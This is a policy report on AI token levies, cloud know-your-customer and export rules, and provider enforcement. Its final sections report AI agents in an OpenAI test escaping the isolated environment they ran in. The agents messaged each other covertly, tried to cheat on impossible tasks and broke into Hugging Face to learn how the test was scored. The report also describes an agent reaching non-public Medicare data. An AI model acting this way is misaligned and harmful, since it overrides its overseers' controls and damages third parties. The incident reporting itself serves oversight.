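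Chicago required car rental agencies within three miles of the city to charge the tax to Chicago residents, on the assumption that they would drive the cars in the city. In *Hertz Corp. v. City of Chicago* (2017), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the city could not tax rentals outside its borders on that assumption. A city that taxed every API customer with a local billing address could face a similar challenge, because a company with its head office in Chicago may have most of its programmers elsewhere.

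### Foreign providers

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, called Cuban's proposal "just a tax on U.S. companies" that would make foreign models more attractive. Friedman likewise expects American businesses to send more of their requests to providers abroad.

This criticism is right about a levy that applies only to American companies. It is weaker against a levy on all sales to customers in the United States, because a foreign provider would owe the same amount. States have taxed out-of-state retailers in this way since *Wayfair*. It is harder to make a foreign company pay when it has no staff or property in the country. Large providers that want American corporate customers would probably comply, but a small one could ignore the bill.

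The government could then require business customers to pay the levy on AI they buy abroad. American households almost never paid the equivalent use tax on their online shopping, but businesses should comply more often because they keep accounts and want to deduct their costs. A company that deducts $1 million in payments to a foreign API provider has already reported the purchase on its tax return.

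The rate also affects how many customers leave. A 3 percent levy on $100,000 of AI use costs $3,000, which is probably too little to make a company rewrite its software or send confidential data to an unfamiliar provider. The 50-cent charge, however, would triple the price of the cheap model above.

Taxes on data centres have a different weakness. They depend on where the machines are, so a provider could lawfully avoid them by serving American customers from abroad. According to Leddy, researchers at the Tax Foundation have a related concern about proposals to end a tax break for US data centres. They think ending it could drive investment overseas. Building a data centre takes a long time, but a company that already owns one in another country can send requests there almost immediately if that one has spare capacity.

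Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* nevertheless suggests taxing inputs such as the use of cloud computing, because AI companies may place their revenue in countries with low taxes. This would work best if the tax were based on the cloud customer's location, because a tax based on where the machines are would raise little revenue for a country that has few data centres but many AI users.

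Smaller countries also risk retaliation if they impose a levy, since most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. A country acting alone might therefore decide not to collect a levy, even if it has good records of what it is owed. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce token levies together so that they are harder to punish.

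### Self-hosted models

A company that runs an open-weight model for itself has no token sales to tax. Irwin and colleagues regard this as an open problem. They suggest research on an international register of advanced chips and on hardware that reports how its owner uses it.

Cuban would exempt these models. The exemption makes the levy easier to run but gives heavy users a reason to leave their API provider. The AI Daily Brief warns that large firms could avoid the levy by hosting their own models while smaller competitors kept paying it.

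Casar's bill would charge the company that deploys an open-weight model if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This rule would be hard to enforce. Suppose a hospital installs a model to transcribe doctors' notes and later leaves two typing jobs vacant. It could say it installed the model to improve its records and cut the jobs because of its budget. The tax authority would have to discover that the hospital had a model, determine why the hospital used it, and estimate the value of tokens that were never sold.

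Self-hosting would be easier to tax if the hospital rented its chips, because a tax on cloud services would cover this use without anyone counting tokens. If the hospital owned the chips, no intermediary would see the work. The electricity tax would not apply either, because a few hundred chips in a basement would normally draw less than the 1 megawatt at which that tax begins.

How much AI use would move to avoid a levy depends on the cost of the alternatives. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on an API and could run an equivalent model itself for $1.08 million. A 3 percent levy would raise its API cost to $1.03 million, so it would stay. A 10 percent levy would raise the cost to $1.1 million, giving it a reason to leave. A low rate would lose only customers who were already close to switching, but more would leave if the rate rose steeply with unemployment, as Casar intends.

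Luckey also warned that the government would build a system to track all AI use and punish people who did not report theirs. A percentage levy on sales doesn't need such a system, because the authority could audit a provider's total sales without seeing anyone's prompts. Taxing self-hosted models would require something closer to what Luckey describes. Exempting them from a first levy seems better, even though it gives up some revenue.

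Some state legislators may rule out taxes specifically on the computing power behind AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law from ALEC, an organisation that drafts such laws for American states, would prohibit them. A state that adopted it could not use an AI-specific tax on chip-hours to reach companies that rent machines for their own models. It might still be able to impose a general tax on cloud services, like Chicago's.

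### Would existing taxes be easier to collect?

Muresianu of the Tax Foundation argues that the corporate income tax already covers AI companies' profits. Relying on it would spare the government from creating a new tax base and companies from filing another return. Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, would tax capital income more heavily in general. They doubt that an AI tax could both raise a lot of money and slow the technology down, because a tax that discourages AI use also shrinks its own base.

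Ramzanali replies in effect that AI companies often have no profits to tax. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Casar adds that a tax on AI use would bring in money even if employers laid off workers before AI companies made a profit. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax is not working for large multinational companies.

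These replies are fairly convincing about collection, since a company could not reduce a levy on sales by claiming more costs or moving its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. But an AI company that is losing money would also have to pay the levy or pass it on to customers.

Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation suggests extending VAT to digital services it does not yet cover. For a country that already has VAT, this is probably the simplest option, because providers and tax authorities could use existing VAT returns. It would raise little extra from business customers, who would claim the tax back. A government that wants employers to pay when they replace workers with AI would still need a separate levy.

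## What has come of asking cloud providers to identify and report AI customers?

A tax authority needs to know how much AI people buy. Officials worried about cyberattacks or weapons also want to know who is buying the computing power and what they are building with it. Since 2021 the US government has tried several times to make cloud providers collect this information, mostly about foreign customers, but it has not brought into force a general duty to identify and report AI customers. The main measure to take effect is an export control from November 2026, aimed at data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

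| Measure | Main effect on cloud providers | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2021 | Verify the identity of foreign customers | No final rule |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Report foreign customers who train powerful models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | Both of the above | Still a draft in autumn 2025 |
| Proposed rule, September 2024 | Report on their own large models and computing clusters | Not final when the 2023 order ended |
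| Remote Access Security Act | Follow any limits that the Commerce Department sets on remote use of chips | Passed the House in January 2026, pending in the Senate in July |
| Cloud Security Act | Report suspected misuse if they choose to | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Export rule, November 2026 | Obtain a licence to serve large Chinese customers from abroad | In force |

### From hackers to AI training

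President Trump signed the first order on January 19, 2021, at the end of his first term. It required the Commerce Department to write rules making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move on before investigators can trace them.

President Biden's order of October 2023 extended this approach to AI by adding reports on foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used by then.

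In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a report on a training run would have contained the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and the means and source of payment. A provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have been exempt from the identity checks.

A provider has most of this information in its billing records. Deciding which training runs to report was harder. The draft covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters and capabilities that could aid "malicious cyber-enabled activity", a category that included tricking people into revealing passwords and generating misinformation. Lu points out that the draft did not say who would determine a model's capabilities or how.

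Suppose a Brazilian company rents American chips to train a large model that answers customer emails. The same model could almost certainly write a convincing fraudulent email. The cloud provider could report every large foreign training run to be safe, or it could try to judge each model by looking at the customer's work. Tax advisers seem to have reported when in doubt under the EU's equally vague DAC6 rules, and cloud providers would probably have done the same.

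A hacker with a stolen passport scan and payment card might pass an identity check. The checks would also require honest foreign customers to hand over more information, so American providers had reason to fear losing some of them to foreign competitors that asked for less.

The Commerce Department's second proposal, in September 2024, relied on self-reporting. Companies that trained models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or that owned very large computing clusters, would have reported to the government every quarter. A cloud provider with a large enough cluster would have reported on its own machines and models, but not on its customers.

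Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before either proposal became final. This removed the basis for reports on AI training but left the 2021 order on customer identity in place. In autumn 2025, Lu still described the January 2024 rule as a draft.

### A know-your-customer scheme, step by step

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a scheme that avoids the problem of judging a model's capabilities. It borrows from the rules for banks and would work roughly like this:

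1. The government sets a threshold in total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4.
2. The cloud provider adds up the chip-hours on each customer's bills and converts them into operations.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects its registration papers, its tax number and the names of its directors. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and checks the details against government registries.
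4. The customer explains in general terms what the computing power is for. If it plans to sublet the machines, the provider may also look into who will use them.
5. The provider compares the customer with high-risk profiles that the government has written. Warning signs could include a place on a sanctions list, funding from an unclear source or a request for far more computing power than the leading models normally need.
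6. The provider reports any customer that matches a profile and refuses service where the law requires it. It keeps records of its decisions and watches for changes in how the customer uses the machines.

Crossing the threshold therefore triggers an identity check, and the provider files a report only if the check turns up a warning sign. It has to judge who the customer is, which is easier than judging what a model might do.

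Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the usual estimate for GPT-4, and a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day and reach the threshold in about 23 days. At 40 percent of capacity, they would take about 58 days. A provider that knows only the chip-hours has to assume full speed, so it would start the check about five weeks earlier than necessary. This does little harm. For an order this large, the provider could usually do the check before the customer's first day, because the contract often states how much computing power the customer is buying.

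The threshold would need frequent revision, so the scheme depends on officials who understand the technology. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used to train leading models to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate it would grow 8- to 64-fold in three years, and a threshold set in 2023 would soon apply to many companies well behind the leaders. But developers also learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

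### What the banks' experience suggests

Checking customers can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers much more than identity checks. The 2024 federal budget also set aside $229 million for the agency that enforces the banking rules.

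Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less than the banking rules, because in 2023 the threshold would have covered only a handful of models. Companies training models of that size could also afford to comply, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. The January 2024 proposal would have been closer to banking, since its identity checks applied to foreign customers whether or not their work involved AI.

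Banking also shows that a reporting duty can have little effect for years. American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Customers reacted too. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. An AI company could similarly divide a project among several accounts or cloud providers. In the example above, a customer that rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers would look to each like a company a quarter of its size.

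A provider can look for linked accounts among its own customers, as many already do to catch people who break their terms of service. Competing providers would have to share information to find a customer that has split its work between them, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this. The government could avoid that problem by collecting the usage totals itself, but it would then hold records on many customers who had done nothing to attract attention. Splitting a training run also slows it down, because chips in different data centres exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building.

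The scheme deliberately excludes smaller specialised models, some of which might help people design biological or chemical weapons. Egan and Heim leave those to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to include them would produce too many reports for officials to handle. The scheme also excludes inference, so officials would learn little from it about how people use a model after it is trained.

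### The Shenzhen University case

In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account that gave it access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which American rules barred from sale to China. Reuters found the purchase in public Chinese procurement papers, which showed at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services.

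The arrangement did not necessarily break any American law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. The university could therefore rent access to hardware that it could not buy.

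It had also bought the service through an intermediary, so Amazon's direct customer was another company. The procurement papers do not show whether Amazon knew who the final user was. A journalist with access to a public database may have known more about the customer than Amazon did. Simple identity checks would not have identified the final user, because the intermediary could have shown genuine papers of its own. Amazon would have had to ask who was behind the purchase, and the intermediary would have had to answer honestly.

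Egan and Heim's scheme would almost certainly have missed the university too, because the purchase was so small. At an illustrative price of $4 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 7,000 chip-hours, or at most about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is about one eight-hundredth of the threshold in the example above. Egan and Heim would probably accept this, since they don't consider Chinese use of a small number of advanced chips a strategic concern. The case is better evidence that providers can lose track of their final users than that this customer was dangerous.

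A subsidiary can similarly hide the real customer. If a Chinese company sets up a firm in Singapore, the cloud provider sees a Singaporean customer with a local address and bank account. For physical chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a supplier needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is. To apply the same test, a cloud provider has to trace ownership, sometimes through several countries with different company registers.

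### What the US Constitution allows

Lu argues that some forms of monitoring could be unconstitutional. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches normally restricts only the government, but a court might treat a private cloud provider as the government's agent if it inspects customers' data only because the law requires it. Searching training data for signs of a cyberweapon might fall into this category, while checking for stolen payment cards protects the provider's own business.

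The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu thinks this third-party doctrine probably limits cloud customers' protection for records of how much computing power they used, but not for content they have encrypted. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, and they advertise services that prevent even their own staff from reading it. A customer who pays for such a service has a good reason to expect privacy. The provider's terms of service could weaken that claim, but only if they are clear and specific about what the customer agrees to.

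The First Amendment limits what the government can force people to say. Lu thinks the government can require providers to report routine facts about computing use, but sees a problem with making them give opinions, such as whether a model is dangerous. Lu also argues that an order to write decryption software would probably be compelled speech, because code can be a form of expression.

| What the government demands | Lu's view |
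|---|---|
| Computing power used, length of a training run | Probably permissible |
| The provider's judgment of a model's risks | May raise First Amendment concerns |
| The contents of encrypted data | May be an unconstitutional search |
| New software to decrypt customers' data | Probably compelled speech |

The argument about decryption software is the least certain of these. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question.

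Supporters of monitoring can reply that they do not need the protected data. According to Egan and Heim, a provider can already learn a good deal from the customer's order and chip-hours. Lu accepts reports based on such information, so Lu and these supporters disagree less than they first appear to.

Billing data is enough to apply a rule based on a computing threshold, but not the January 2024 proposal, because chip-hours don't indicate whether a model would be useful for cyberattacks. A government that limits itself to billing data cannot learn what a customer is building unless it asks the customer.

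Even a requirement to report billing data may be open to legal challenge, because a cloud provider could object on its own behalf, as Airbnb did in New York, whatever rights its customers have. A requirement to report only customers above a high threshold would be easier to defend than a demand for the whole customer list.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union also uses a computing threshold, but places the duty on the developer. Under its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission. The Act does not require the cloud provider to confirm the developer's figure, although the provider could often estimate it from its billing records. A separate EU law, NIS2, requires cloud companies to protect their own systems and report serious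 security incidents. British regulations from 2018 impose similar duties, but neither these nor NIS2 were designed to reveal who is training AI.

China's rules come closer to the aim of the 2021 American order. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies that sell cloud services to verify their customers' real identities. The law is meant to catch fraudsters, not to track AI, and it does not require companies to report when a customer trains a large model. Lu notes that recent policy discussions suggest China may also be considering measures based on computing power.

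Because the rules differ, a developer who wanted to avoid an American identity check could rent machines from a foreign provider whose government had no such rule. Egan and Heim therefore want the United States to persuade its allies to adopt the same standards, as governments did for banks through an international body that publishes a list of countries with weak controls. They also think American influence over the supply of chips would help, because most foreign providers need those chips.

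### Bills to close the cloud loophole

Members of Congress have focused on the gap that Shenzhen University used. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology as it already regulates exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the month before (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

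The bill would not itself make any cloud provider check or report a customer. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that BIS would decide later which countries, chips and uses to restrict. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024, and the current one was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July 2026. Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of a larger defence bill.

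*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the bill of that name but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If a law covers only the rental of whole machines, a provider might offer the same chips as a ready-made training service and claim that the law does not apply.

Two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This permission may matter because a 1986 federal privacy law generally restricts companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. Voluntary reports would also be less likely than mandatory ones to make the provider a government agent. But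 providers would gain little by reporting paying customers, and they wouldn't have to look for misuse.

BIS had meanwhile begun to make identity checks a condition of chip sales. A January 15 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers of certain advanced chips to run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries. This list does report cloud customers to the government, but much of the information has to come from a Chinese company that BIS would find difficult to inspect.

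### The November 2026 export rule

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a much broader rule without waiting for Congress, and it took effect three days later. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the rule came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

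The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know it will supply certain companies with a significant amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China. If a data centre abroad begins serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. The bureau decides applications case by case.

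"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For Nvidia's H100, that is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This threshold measures how much capacity a customer can use at once, while Egan and Heim's measures the total computing a customer has done. Capacity is easier to check because the provider knows it when signing the contract. The new threshold is also much stricter. At 40 percent of their capacity, 760 such chips would need about two years to perform the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the earlier example. Shenzhen University's $28,000 would still have been far too little to reach the new threshold on its own.

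A data centre operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up capacity across data centres that are linked and share work as a single system. The rule does not clearly cover a customer that rents 500 chips from each of two unconnected companies.

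Data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This is the rule's main know-your-customer duty. It addresses the subsidiary problem more directly than the 2021 order did, but resellers still make it hard to carry out.

The data centre would need to know even more to apply one exemption, which lets companies continue to rent chips without a licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos. It cannot tell from chip-hours whether a Chinese retailer is running a recommender system or training a language model. The power and network readings that providers can collect might help distinguish training from inference, but recommender systems need training too. The data centre will probably have to rely largely on what the customer tells it.

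The rule does not create a regular report on AI customers like the one in Biden's order, so the government will learn about them mainly through licence applications. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption gives American cloud companies that build data centres in those countries a strong reason to file.

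This gives the United States leverage over foreign data centres that an ordinary reporting law would not. A Malaysian operator might ignore a demand from Washington for its customer list, but it needs American chips to stay in business. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The leverage weakens once the chips have arrived, since BIS then depends on the operator to notice a change of customer and apply for another licence. A data centre inside the United States that serves a Chinese company seems to fall outside the rule, because no chip leaves the country. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case.

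Data centres abroad that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies. Some have long-standing contracts that looked lawful under the bureau's old position. Morrison Foerster calls some of the claims in the rule about the legality of those arrangements "contestable". Companies can comment until January 19.

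## Can providers be relied on to enforce safety rules?

A provider that has checked a customer's identity still doesn't know what the customer will do with the service. To enforce a safety rule, the provider has to detect misuse and cut off the people responsible. API providers already do this, mostly under their own terms of service rather than because a law requires it.

In 2026, however, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. No customer was to blame, so the company had to detect, stop and report its own failures. A provider that is good at enforcing rules on its customers may be bad at enforcing them on itself.

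### What providers have caught

An API provider handles every prompt and reply, so it can search them automatically and close an account within minutes. The police would generally need a warrant to read the same text, and help from another government to reach a suspect abroad.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names.

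OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs to hide their location. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that they mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and that OpenAI mostly did not see them using its models to create campaign material. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the operators boasted in these reports of getting false stories into news outlets. OpenAI would have had much less to find if they had written the reports themselves.

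Anthropic disclosed a larger case in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. Despite Anthropic's regional restrictions, they allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

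Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic had to work out that thousands of apparently separate customers were connected.

Stricter identity checks would make such schemes more expensive. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI might require organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some future models through its API. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under a similar rule, anyone who wanted thousands of accounts would need thousands of IDs. But they could still buy access from people who had already passed the check, much as some overseas sellers in Britain bought marketplace accounts from private individuals.

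Banned users also come back or go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's follow-up, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), says such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Each provider may therefore see only a harmless-looking part of a larger scheme.

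### Why the catches don't give a detection rate

The share of misuse that a provider detects is:

*detection rate = cases caught ÷ (cases caught + cases missed)*

Published reports cover only the banned networks that OpenAI chose to describe. If OpenAI bans twice as many networks next year, it may have become better at finding them, or there may be twice as many to find.

The reports also give little information about how long misuse lasted before anyone noticed. The Russian operators claimed to have used a fake email address in one of their schemes in May 2026, five months before OpenAI's report, but OpenAI may have banned them well before publishing it.

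Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives more detail about a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims. By then the hackers had tried to get into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The ten days don't include the time the hackers were active before Anthropic detected them.

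A government could estimate an API provider's detection rate by comparing the influence operations it finds with those another company finds. Suppose the provider finds 60 operations, a social network independently finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The provider caught 20 of the network's 50, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all operations, there were about 150 in total. The true rate is probably lower than 40 percent, because operations that are easy for one company to notice are usually easy for the other.

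Testers could also open accounts and attempt forbidden but harmless tasks, much as officials sometimes send teenagers into shops to try to buy alcohol. This would show how often a provider stops ordinary misuse, though few testers could imitate a capable intelligence agency.

### What banks and platforms report

American banks have reported on their customers for decades. A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when a transaction of $5,000 or more might involve crime. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

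The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of reports. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to follow-up from law enforcement.

This figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. In 2020, GAO estimated that more than 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

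Similarly, American online platforms that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The law does not require platforms to search for such material. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024) puts the share of reports that lead to arrests in the United States at about 5 to 8 percent. Police officers interviewed for the paper said they struggled to pick out the most urgent cases, partly because platforms often left out important details.

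| | Banks' suspicious activity reports | Platforms' child-abuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must judge | Whether a payment might involve crime | Whether material appears to be illegal |
| Volume | 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 | 20.5 million in 2024 |
| Known result | 4% led to a follow-up at the median bank | About 5–8% led to an arrest |
| Penalty for failing to report | Can reach billions of dollars in extreme cases | Up to $850,000 for a large platform's first offence |
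| Usual penalty for a useless report | None | None |

The last two rows explain much of the volume. Suppose a report costs a company $100 to file, and failing to report a real criminal costs it $1 million. The company saves money by reporting whenever:

*chance of crime × $1,000,000 > $100*

The provider should therefore report any customer with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a criminal. Near that threshold, the authority receives thousands of reports about innocent people for each useful one, and pays staff to read them.

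In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a study of money-laundering enforcement, Takáts (2011) finds that high fines for missed cases make banks report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes the reports less informative. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A fee would make banks more selective, but it might also lead them not to report doubtful cases that turn out to matter.

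AI providers would probably over-report even more. Platforms can recognise many illegal images by comparing them with a database of known ones, whereas a question about explosives might come from a terrorist, a mining engineer or a novelist. Providers also already have reason to fear prosecution. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after authorities reviewed chat logs of the accused gunman in a university shooting, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). A company that expects to be prosecuted whenever a customer turns violent will be tempted to report everyone who asks about ammunition.

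A narrower duty would work better. Providers could report facts they can establish, such as a banned customer returning under a new name or a group of accounts with forged documents. They could report the content of conversations only for specific and credible threats.

### Blocking the wrong people

Providers can also refuse service to people who need it. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, its security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events. The Record reported that the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's. The team switched to an open-weight model that had no such filter and ran it on its own machines.

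The filters blocked the defenders but not the attacking agents, which were running without their own filters. Providers can reduce this problem by giving verified security teams wider access, but those teams would have to apply before an emergency.

Wrongly accused customers may have nowhere to appeal. In 2022, the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account, which held his email, photographs and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google would not restore the account.

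A small firm whose product depends on one model could suffer similar damage if it lost access to its AI provider. A cloud provider's decision could affect far more people, because shutting off an AI company's machines would also cut off all of that company's customers.

Providers may have commercial reasons for a ban too. The three companies that Anthropic accused are its competitors. If the accusations are true, Anthropic had good grounds to act. But a provider with a legal duty to enforce safety rules could use that duty as an excuse to ban a rival. A law that creates such a duty should make providers give reasons for a ban and offer an appeal to someone outside the company. Security might justify withholding some details, such as how the provider detected the account.

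### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and was running them in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software store. Many had received impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

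OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents have reached the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the software store, and takes it offline |
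| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In its report, OpenAI instead attributes the discovery to its own alert on July 19, though it used details from Hugging Face to confirm the connection.

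OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of July 20, its staff disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the model family mainly responsible. It could technically have stopped the agents in June too, but the staff on call did not think they needed to stop the test.

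### The Medicare breach

An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents the government released to parliament.

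OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. It therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone affected.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient-level records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

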